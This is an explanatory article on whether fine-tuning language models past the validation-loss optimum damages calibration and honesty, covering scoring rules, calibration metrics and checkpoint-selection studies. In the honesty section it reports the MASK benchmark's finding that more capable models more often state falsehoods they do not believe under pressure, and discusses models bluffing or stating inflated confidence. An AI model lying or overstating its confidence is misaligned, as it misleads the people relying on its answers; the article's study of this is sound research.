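# Does fine-tuning past the likelihood optimum damage a language model's calibration and honesty?

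## What does it mean to fine-tune a model past the likelihood optimum?

A large language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on example answers. They often continue after its predictions of new examples have started to get worse, because the answers it generates keep getting better. This raises the question of whether people can still trust the model, since its probabilities are useful only if they match how often things turn out that way, and it should say "certainly" only when it has good grounds.

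### From scores to answers

The network inside a language model first produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words:

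| Next word | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.1 | At temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, which widens the gaps between them and sharpens the probabilities. A temperature of 10 shrinks the gaps so much that the four words become almost equally likely. Temperature never changes the order of the words, so a developer can use it to make a model's next-token probabilities more or less confident without changing which token is most likely.

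To write an answer, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the passage and computes new probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the question is who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, and the model gives 0.8 to "Charles" and then 0.95 to "Darwin". The answer "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The answer "Darwin" makes the same claim and might have probability 0.15. The probability that the model will name Darwin is therefore higher than the probability of either answer alone. Some disagreements about calibration arise because some researchers measured the probability of a particular string of words and others measured the probability of a claim.

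### The stages of training

The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the usual order of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes first, the developer collects prompts with example answers written by people or stronger models, and trains the base model to predict the tokens of those answers. Preference training follows. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language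 model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one.

Pretraining and SFT both train the model to give a target text high probability. Reinforcement learning has no target text and instead trains the model to produce outputs that receive a high score. A model can maximize that score by putting all its probability on one good answer, even if other answers were nearly as likely to be right. SFT keeps the objective that makes probabilities meaningful, so its side effects on them are less obvious than those of reinforcement learning.

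### Losses, epochs and the optimum

The standard measure of prediction is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the four-word example, if the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Averaging log loss over many tokens gives one number for how well a model predicts a body of text.

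Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average log loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 3 means the model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among three tokens. Because both measures are per token, Jurafsky and Martin advise against comparing perplexities between models that tokenize text differently. Comparing one model with itself at different points in training avoids that problem.

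An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. Fine-tuning sets are small compared with a pretraining corpus, so developers can train on them for several epochs. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, list recent recipes ranging from two epochs over more than two million examples (Olmo 3) to fifteen epochs over a small curated set (LIMO).

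During these passes a developer can track two losses. Training loss is the average log loss on the examples the model is learning from. Validation loss is the average on similar examples that the developer has held out. Both fall at first, as the model picks up what the examples have in common. Then the paths separate. Training loss keeps falling, because the model can always memorize more of the exact wording it has already seen. Validation loss reaches a minimum and climbs, because memorized wording is no help with new examples. These invented figures show the pattern:

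| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation perplexity | Answers that judges rate as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 2.86 | 52% |
| **2 (likelihood optimum)** | **0.84** | **0.98** | **2.66** | **58%** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.04 | 2.83 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.17 | 3.22 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.34 | 3.82 | 66% |

The likelihood optimum is the point in training where validation loss is lowest, here the end of epoch 2. A developer would keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from that point if they cared about prediction, but the one from epoch 5 if they cared about the measure in the last column.

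Real curves look much like the invented one. *Don't Repeat Yourself*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning models to write programs, reports validation losses of 0.409, 0.389, 0.444 and 0.501 after epochs 1, 2, 3 and 5 on one set of programming problems. Perplexity therefore rose from 1.48 at the optimum to 1.65 at the end. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. Validation loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then rose through the eighth, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Tripling the number of examples lowered the whole curve but barely changed the epoch at which it reached its minimum.

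The likelihood optimum can be hard to pinpoint. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a classic paper on when to stop training neural networks, shows a small network's validation curve that had sixteen local minima before serious overfitting began. Fine-tuning studies usually measure only a handful of checkpoints, so they locate the optimum to the nearest epoch at best. The optimum also depends on the held-out examples. A model at the optimum is the best available predictor of what the writers of those examples would have written, including their mistakes.

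### Calibration, sample quality and honesty

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A mechanic who says "I'm 70% sure it's the alternator" is well calibrated if, over many such cars, it is the alternator 70% of the time. To test a language model the same way, gather the answers to which it gave 70% confidence and count how many were right. The confidence may come from the token probabilities, from how often repeated samples agree, or from a figure the model writes in its answer, and these can give different values.

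Sample quality is how good a model's generated answers are. For example, a tenant who asks for a letter to a landlord and gets two drafts judges sample quality when choosing which one to send. Researchers collect such judgments from people, reward models, or automatic checks of correctness. These judgments are based only on the generated answer, not on the probability the model gave to it or to the alternatives.

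A model's quality can rise while its likelihood on held-out text falls. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found this in pretraining. As a model went over the same text for 64 epochs, its validation loss rose, yet the gap between right and wrong options on multiple-choice questions kept widening. Picking the right option requires only that it score above the others, while log loss depends on its actual probability. Quality and likelihood often diverge in fine-tuning too, but not always. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model for simulated household tasks that reached its lowest validation loss within the first few of fifty epochs, while its success rate could keep improving until much later. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, however, the epoch with the lowest validation loss was also among the best for finding at least one working program in a large batch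 of samples, a measure that benefits from variety.

Honesty is asserting only what one's own information supports, with the confidence it supports. A colleague who half remembers a timetable and tells you that the train definitely leaves at 6:10 is being slightly dishonest, even if the train does leave then. If the colleague instead reads you the time from a timetable that neither of you knows is out of date, the answer is honest but wrong.

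*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers prompt a model in a setting that creates pressure to state something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They then ask about the same fact several times without pressure and treat the model's consistent answer as its belief. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the fact, and honesty is whether the statement matches the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models also differed in how their makers had fine-tuned them, so the second correlation does not show that scale causes lying, but it does show that a rising accuracy score is not evidence of rising honesty.

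However, MASK covers only part of this question. It counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief the model holds, and it excludes cases where the model has no such belief. A model that has learned to bluff would do much of its bluffing in those cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, sets a wider standard. Under this standard, the model should avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, which makes calibration part of honesty. The standard exempts performative assertions, such as a persuasive essay that a user has requested, because neither the user nor the model takes them for the model's own view.

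Honesty in this wider sense is hard to measure because it requires comparing an answer with something inside the model. For that reason, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured truthfulness instead in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They ran the SFT stage of OpenAI's InstructGPT for sixteen epochs, although the model had begun to overfit on validation loss after one.

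### The question

A developer has two checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run, one at the likelihood optimum and one from a later epoch. The later checkpoint predicts held-out answers less well but writes better ones, so the developer picks it. Are its probabilities still calibrated, and does it still make only claims it has grounds for?

A rise in validation loss does not establish that calibration has worsened. Suppose an early checkpoint answers a hundred yes-or-no questions, giving each answer a probability of 0.70, and gets 70 right. Its average log loss is 0.61. A later checkpoint gives each answer a probability of 0.99 and gets 75 right. It is more accurate, but its loss rises to 1.16 because it is badly overconfident. Now suppose instead that the later checkpoint has only settled into one way of phrasing its answers. Asked who wrote a book, it nearly always writes "Charles Darwin",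 while the held-out answers are divided between that and "It was Charles Darwin". Validation loss rises here too, but the model's confidence that Darwin wrote the book may be as reliable as before. Most tokens in a long answer are a matter of wording, so changes in phrasing could account for much of the rise in validation loss. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring calibration directly.

The second question also needs its own evidence. A model can write "I'm not sure" in the right places even if its token probabilities are overconfident. It can also write "certainly" everywhere because the example answers it was trained on did, even if its probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

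Both questions concern the step from the likelihood optimum to the later checkpoint. The step from the base model to the optimum shows the effects of SFT even when the developer stops at the optimum. Preference training and reinforcement learning come after both steps and have their own effects. A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant combines all these effects, so it cannot by itself show whether extra epochs caused any of the damage.

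Even "extra epochs" can mean two things. O'Neill and colleagues made more passes over a fixed set of examples, so their longer runs also involved more training in total. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed and repeated a smaller set of examples more times, comparing, for instance, 128 epochs on 400 examples with one epoch on 51,200. The first design tests what happens when a developer lets a run continue. The second comes closer to isolating the effect of repetition, but it also changes how many different examples the model sees.

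## How do scoring rules reward truthful probabilities, and how is calibration measured?

SFT lowers log loss, one of a family of scores that statisticians and weather forecasters developed to judge forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". Under these scores, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes the reported probabilities and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. Treat that number as a loss, so that lower is better. Let L(r, q) be the average loss of a forecaster who reports the probabilities r when outcomes really occur with probabilities q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if

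L(q, q) ≤ L(r, q) for every r and q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when r = q. (They work with rewards, which turns the inequality round.) Under a proper rule, no report beats the truth. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report does worse.

For an event that happens with probability q, the average log loss of a report r is −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is (r − q) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above it. The average loss is therefore lowest only at r = q, which makes log loss strictly proper.

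The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Its average works out to (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when r = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper too. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every value.)

The table below shows how different reported probabilities score when the true probability is 0.7. Lower is better in the two loss columns, and higher is better in the last two.

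| Report | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected accuracy | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| **0.7** | **0.611** | **0.210** | 0.70 | 0.580 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.70 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.70 | 0.696 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.70 | 0.700 |

Both losses are lowest at 0.7, but log loss penalizes overconfidence more. Moving from 0.7 to 0.99 more than doubles the log loss but raises the Brier score by only 40%. A few confident mistakes can therefore account for much of a rise in validation loss.

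Accuracy is how often the outcome with the higher reported probability occurs. If an event happens 70% of the time, every reported probability above 0.5 gives the same 70% accuracy, so a developer who picks checkpoints by accuracy alone has no reason to prefer a model that reports 0.7 to one that reports 0.99. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, accuracy is proper but not strictly proper.

The linear score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose "yes" has a 0.7 chance of being correct and the forecaster reports probability r for it. The expected score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which is highest at r = 1 rather than r = 0.7, so the linear score is improper. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can create the same incentive. A model that samples "yes" with probability r and "no" otherwise, and earns a point when the sampled answer is right, has the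 same expected reward.

In SFT, the forecast is the model's distribution over the next token, and the outcome is the token in the example answer. Because the log of a product is the sum of the logs, the token losses add up to the log loss of the whole answer. The objective is therefore strictly proper for whole answers as well as single tokens. But the "true probabilities" are how often the example writers would give each answer, including mistaken ones. If 30% of them would write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model minimizes its expected log loss by giving that claim a probability of 30%.

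Strict propriety also does not guarantee that training finds the best report. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that logistic regression, a simple model fit by minimizing log loss, can be badly miscalibrated when its curve has the wrong shape for the data. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated when no simple adjustment of its outputs could lower its loss much.

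### Why a better score can go with worse calibration

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which days are more likely to be rainy. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who knows only that rate can achieve perfect calibration by predicting a 30% chance of rain every day.

Suppose that checkpoints A and B answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Checkpoint A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Checkpoint B uses three levels:

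| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Checkpoint A is perfectly calibrated and checkpoint B is overconfident at every level, but B has a better Brier score (0.153 against 0.210) and log loss (0.481 against 0.611) because it separates answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong.

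The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that make this visible. Suppose that n of the N answers have confidence c, that a fraction a of those answers are right, and that a fraction ā of all the answers are right. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = the sum over confidence levels of (n/N)(c − a)²
- resolution = the sum over confidence levels of (n/N)(a − ā)²
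- uncertainty = ā(1 − ā)

For checkpoint B this gives 0.0115 − 0.0690 + 0.2100 = 0.1525. Checkpoint A has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so its total is just the last term, 0.2100.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the decomposition with almost no algebra. B's original confidences have a Brier score of 0.1525. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy at its level, so that 0.95 becomes 0.90, 0.75 becomes 0.55 and 0.35 becomes 0.25, improves the score to 0.1410. The improvement of 0.0115 is the calibration error. Giving every answer the overall accuracy of 0.70 instead produces a score of 0.2100, and the difference of 0.0690 between this score and that of the corrected confidences is the resolution.

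The same subtraction works for log loss, where B's score splits into 0.036 − 0.166 + 0.611. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits this way, so a change in log loss can come from any of the three parts.

Calibration error is easier to repair than poor resolution. A table of corrections built from held-out answers is enough to replace 0.95 with 0.90. But if a model gives the same confidence to its good and bad answers, the table will also give them the same corrected confidence, so it cannot restore resolution.

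Meteorologists can treat the uncertainty term in this formula as irreducible because it depends only on the weather, but when the event is "the model's answer is right", the term depends on the model. If a later checkpoint raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.09, and the Brier score can improve by 0.12 with no change in calibration error or resolution.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

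To look at calibration separately, researchers draw a reliability diagram. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, then plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin. A large gap may therefore come from only a few answers.

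Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = the sum over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If each of checkpoint B's three levels is a bin, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.09. On average, B's confidence is nine percentage points away from its accuracy. Checkpoint A's ECE is 0.

ECE is by far the most common calibration measure in the literature on language models, but it has several known faults. One is that binning can hide errors in opposite directions, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. For example, a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 might hold ten answers with confidence 0.61, eight of them right, and ten with confidence 0.69, five of them right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though each group's confidence differs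 from its accuracy by 0.19.

Small samples inflate ECE instead. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, a bin of ten answers at 70% confidence will show an average gap of about 0.11 between confidence and accuracy by chance. With a thousand answers in the bin, the average gap falls to about 0.01. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins with equal numbers of answers give more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

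A bigger problem when comparing checkpoints is that the bias depends on accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) finds less bias in more accurate models. If a later checkpoint is more accurate, part of any apparent improvement in its ECE may come from this smaller bias.

ECE also usually covers only the answer that the model ranks first. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which catalogs 82 such measures, distinguishes this from two stricter standards. Class-wise calibration checks the probabilities of each possible answer separately, and full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. The difference matters when ignoring an unlikely answer would be dangerous, for example when there is a 5% chance that a chest pain is a heart attack.

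Even for the top answer, pooling predictions across labels can hide miscalibration. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives an example of a predictor whose ECE is 0 when predictions are pooled but 0.4 when it is calculated separately for each predicted label. A model would produce those figures if it gave every answer a probability of 0.6, answered "yes" and "no" equally often, and was always right when it answered "yes" but right only one time in five when it answered "no".

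### Smooth ECE

Even the ideal ECE, computed with no bins and unlimited data, can change sharply when a model's probabilities barely change. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to every answer and half of them are right, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence rises to 0.501 on the right answers and falls to 0.499 on the wrong ones, every answer at 0.501 is right and every answer at 0.499 is wrong, so the ECE rises to 0.499. Binned ECE is still 0 after this change if both values fall in the same bin, but 0.499 if a bin boundary separates them.

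Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, remove the jump by replacing bins with a moving average. For each answer, they subtract the confidence from the outcome (1 or 0). At each point on the confidence scale, they average these differences, giving most weight to answers with nearby confidence. They then average the absolute values of these local averages, giving more weight to points with more answers nearby. In the example, the differences at 0.499 and 0.501 nearly cancel, so the smooth ECE stays close to 0.

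A wider averaging window smooths away more error. Błasiok and Nakkiran tie the window's width to the size of the error, so researchers have no setting to tune. If their measure equals 0.05, then some adjustment of the confidences, possibly with a random element, would make them perfectly calibrated while moving them by no more than 0.05 on average.

Older results with binned ECE are still worth reading. Chidambaram et al. (*How Flawed Is ECE?*, 2024) compared binned ECE with their own smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two closely tracked each other.

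However, smoothing does not change the result for checkpoint A, which still gets a perfect score by assigning a useless 0.70 to every answer. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues for plotting a measure of sharpness next to calibration error. In that paper, smooth-ECE plots made it hard to choose between two methods of correcting confidence because they omitted sharpness.

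### Measuring the order of answers

Many confidence scores for longer texts, such as the average log probability per token, are not probabilities of being correct. Quality may also be a matter of degree, since a translation can be fairly good. In these cases, researchers measure discrimination, meaning whether outputs with higher confidence are better.

A common measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Throw away the answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of those that remain. Then compare the resulting curve with two others, one for throwing answers away at random and one for always throwing away the worst:

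PRR = (area under the model's curve − area under the random curve) / (area under the perfect curve − area under the random curve)

Suppose a model gives four answers that, from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right and wrong. As we remove the least confident answers one at a time, the accuracy of the rest goes from 50% to 67%, 50% and 100%. In a perfect order, with both right answers ranked above both wrong ones, it would go from 50% to 67%, 100% and 100%. In a random order, it would stay at 50% on average. The gains over random order add up to 67 percentage points for the model and 117 for the perfect order, so the PRR is 67/117, or about 0.57.

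A PRR of 1 means the confidence score ranks the answers perfectly, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance. Below 0, bad answers get more confidence than good ones, which *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls perverse. Details of the calculation vary between papers. The 2020 paper replaces rejected answers with correct ones instead of discarding them, while *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when an AI agent should hand a decision to a larger model, stops the calculation once half the answers have been rejected.

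PRR uses only the order of the confidence levels, so it does not measure calibration. If checkpoint B's confidence levels changed from 0.95, 0.75 and 0.35 to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, its PRR would stay the same, but its ECE would rise from 0.09 to 0.28. *ReDAct* describes PRR as a measure of "discriminative quality", but *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects confidence scores, defines calibration as PRR. Its preference for PRR over ECE is sound because some of its tasks have graded quality scores, but the changes in calibration it reports after fine-tuning are actually changes in discrimination.

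### Where to find a model's confidence

All these measures need a confidence value for each answer, and researchers obtain one in at least four ways.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, and the probability the model assigns to "B" is its confidence in option B. This works poorly for open questions, where the same claim can be worded in many ways.

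Researchers can measure a model's confidence on an open question by sampling many answers and seeing how often they agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use another language model to reduce each answer to a short form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall in the same group. The confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the answer is correct if that group matches the reference answer. They sample at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature near 0, almost every sample would be identical, and agreement would approach 100% however often the model was wrong.

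Researchers can also show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability it assigns to the token "true", called P(True). Or they can ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. If it uses words, the researchers have to choose how to convert them to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offer the model seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and assign them evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

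That paper shows how much the choice of method matters. The researchers took six base models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, went through multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and asked for each model's confidence in all four options in turn. These are the ECEs:

| Base model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
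| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

Gemma 3 4B has the lowest P(True) error of any model but one of the highest errors for stated percentages. A model would get an ECE of 0.46 if it stated 71% confidence in each of four mutually exclusive answers, for a total of 284%.

One option in four is correct, so a model that gave every option a 25% chance would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma 3 4B's low ECE for P(True) shows that its confidence was calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.188 means that it can hardly have separated right options from wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B has a similar ECE but a Brier score of 0.099, so its confidence was also informative.

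One model can give such different results because the methods measure different things. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to one token when asked whether an answer is true, and a model may be better at producing answers than at judging them. A stated percentage is text, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting which number a writer would put after the word "Confidence". Writers who give such figures may favor high ones whether or not the model would be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that proposes this imitation as a cause of overconfident statements.

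Calibration measured from token probabilities can also differ from calibration measured by agreement among samples. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, only one of which carries the fact. The model gives that token a probability of 0.99 but is right 75% of the time. The other 99 tokens affect only the wording and are perfectly calibrated. The average error per token is 0.24 / 100, or 0.0024, which makes the model look almost perfectly calibrated. If we instead sample the answer repeatedly and group the samples by the fact they assert, the error is 0.24.

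The opposite happens in the earlier Darwin example, where the model becomes overconfident only about its wording. Nakkiran and colleagues' definition of calibration allows for both cases because it depends on how the researcher groups the answers. They note that a model may be calibrated for one grouping and not for another.

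## Why do developers keep training after validation loss starts to rise?

Developers of assistants keep training after validation loss starts to rise because they usually want good answers, and since at least 2021 they have reported that answers keep improving past that point. A developer who instead wants the best prediction of what the writers of the training examples would say should stop at the likelihood optimum.

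### Choosing a checkpoint by its answers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 12,725 prompts with answers written by contractors. After a search, they settled on sixteen epochs. Validation loss started to rise early, but the later epochs improved both reward-model scores and people's ratings. They picked the final checkpoint by its reward-model score on held-out prompts, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

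The reward model's score mostly reflects how helpful an answer looks, because the reward model learned from comparisons in which OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a model is becoming more honest.

The same team stopped training other models early. They trained the reward model for one epoch, because further passes quickly raised its validation loss. The models that went on to reinforcement learning had only two epochs of SFT, with some pretraining text mixed in, and the team chose their learning rates to keep validation loss low. The finished InstructGPT therefore did not start from the sixteen-epoch models.

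OpenAI had already selected checkpoints this way for a model that answers questions by browsing the web. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that the reward-model score usually kept improving after validation loss reached its minimum.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for fifteen epochs. They report in an appendix that the quality of the model's answers rose as held-out perplexity rose. They therefore chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, by reading answers to 50 held-out prompts. Crowd workers rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

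The choice of checkpoint can greatly affect a model's benchmark score. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) describes training a model for fifteen epochs on about 4,000 synthetic examples. After each epoch, the researchers had the model answer 100 held-out instructions, and they kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate against a reference, corrected for length. This checkpoint, from epoch 11, scored 29.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model. Another checkpoint from the same run scored 16.5%.

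Developers of reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, also train for several epochs. NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) used four epochs in the first stage for its smallest model and reports that extra epochs help small models most. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), accuracy on mathematics and programming rose until the fifth epoch and then leveled off. DeepSeek-R1 used two or three epochs, and the s1 recipe used five. These papers seldom report when training reached the likelihood optimum. O'Neill and colleagues reached it by about the second epoch on their commercial tasks, so recipes with five or more epochs may well go past it.

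Extra epochs do not always help. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to operate websites by imitating recorded examples. The model completed between 24% and 26% of its tasks regardless of how many epochs it trained for.

### How answers can improve while likelihood falls

Log loss and a human judge react differently to a missed wording. Suppose that at some point in an answer there are three equally good ways to continue, and that writers of held-out answers use them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. An early checkpoint roughly matches those frequencies but gives a tenth of its probability to a mistake. A later one has settled on a favorite:

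| Continuation | Writers | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wording A | 50% | 45% | 97% |
| Good wording B | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| Good wording C | 20% | 18% | 1% |
| Mistake | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| **Average log loss** | | **1.14** | **2.32** |
| **Chance of 20 such choices without a mistake** | | **12%** | **82%** |

The late checkpoint has twice the loss because it gave wordings B and C only 1% each, and half the held-out writers chose one of them. Someone reading a single sample would never notice this, since wording A is just as good, but they would notice mistakes. The late checkpoint makes a tenth as many, and this difference compounds over a long answer.

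During SFT, the model predicts the next token of a text that someone else wrote, but when it generates an answer, it continues from its own tokens, including bad ones. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it may cause one mistake to lead to more. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* suggests it as the likely reason that some overfitting helps on long solutions. That is a conjecture, since the rise in accuracy over five epochs could have several other explanations.

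In this invented case, though, the developer could have kept the early checkpoint and sampled from it at a temperature of one third, which cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to under 1%. If extra epochs only sharpened the probabilities, lowering the temperature would give the same answers without the extra training. It would not help where the mistake is the model's most likely token, because temperature does not change the order of the tokens.

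Scores on multiple-choice tests can also rise while likelihood falls. To score a question, researchers often compare the log loss of each option and count the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Suppose that over many epochs the loss on the right option rises from 2.0 to 2.6, while the loss on a wrong option rises from 2.5 to 3.6. Both options have become less likely, but the right one has gone from 1.6 times as probable as the wrong one to 2.7 times.

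In the 64-epoch run in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, loss rose on both right and wrong options after the model began to overfit, but it rose more on the wrong ones. This is direct evidence that absolute loss can be a poor guide to relative loss. However, the run was pretraining rather than fine-tuning, and the model was ranking given options rather than generating text. For generated text, the paper only hypothesizes that misplaced confidence in inessential tokens does little harm to the answer as a whole. Its programming experiments are consistent with that hypothesis, because validation loss began to rise well before the quality of the programs fell, but they do not test which tokens were responsible for the rise.

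### Hyperfitting

The most extreme demonstration is *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024). Carlsson, Liu and colleagues trained several pretrained models on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, for twenty epochs, until the training loss was close to zero. Validation loss never fell, so the likelihood optimum was the base model itself and all twenty epochs were past it.

The researchers then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 new texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. Human annotators compared the model's continuation with the original text, without any instruction-following involved. The table shows how often they judged the model's version at least as good, for texts of 256 tokens:

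| Model | Base, greedy | Base, nucleus sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 34.4% | not reported | 52.4% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the top tokens that together hold most of the probability (here 90%). After hyperfitting, TinyLlama matched the greedy output of a base model more than sixty times its size.

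Much of the gain comes from fixing a known weakness of greedy decoding. Base models that always take the top token tend to fall into loops. In one example, Llama 3.1 was continuing an article about a cricketer and kept repeating the same sentence about his batting average. Nucleus sampling, in the middle column, is therefore a fairer comparison, and it reduces the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B from 17 percentage points to about 4. On shorter texts of 128 tokens, the improvement disappears, with 50.5% for nucleus sampling and 50.1% for the hyperfitted model. TinyLlama still gained 13 points at both lengths.

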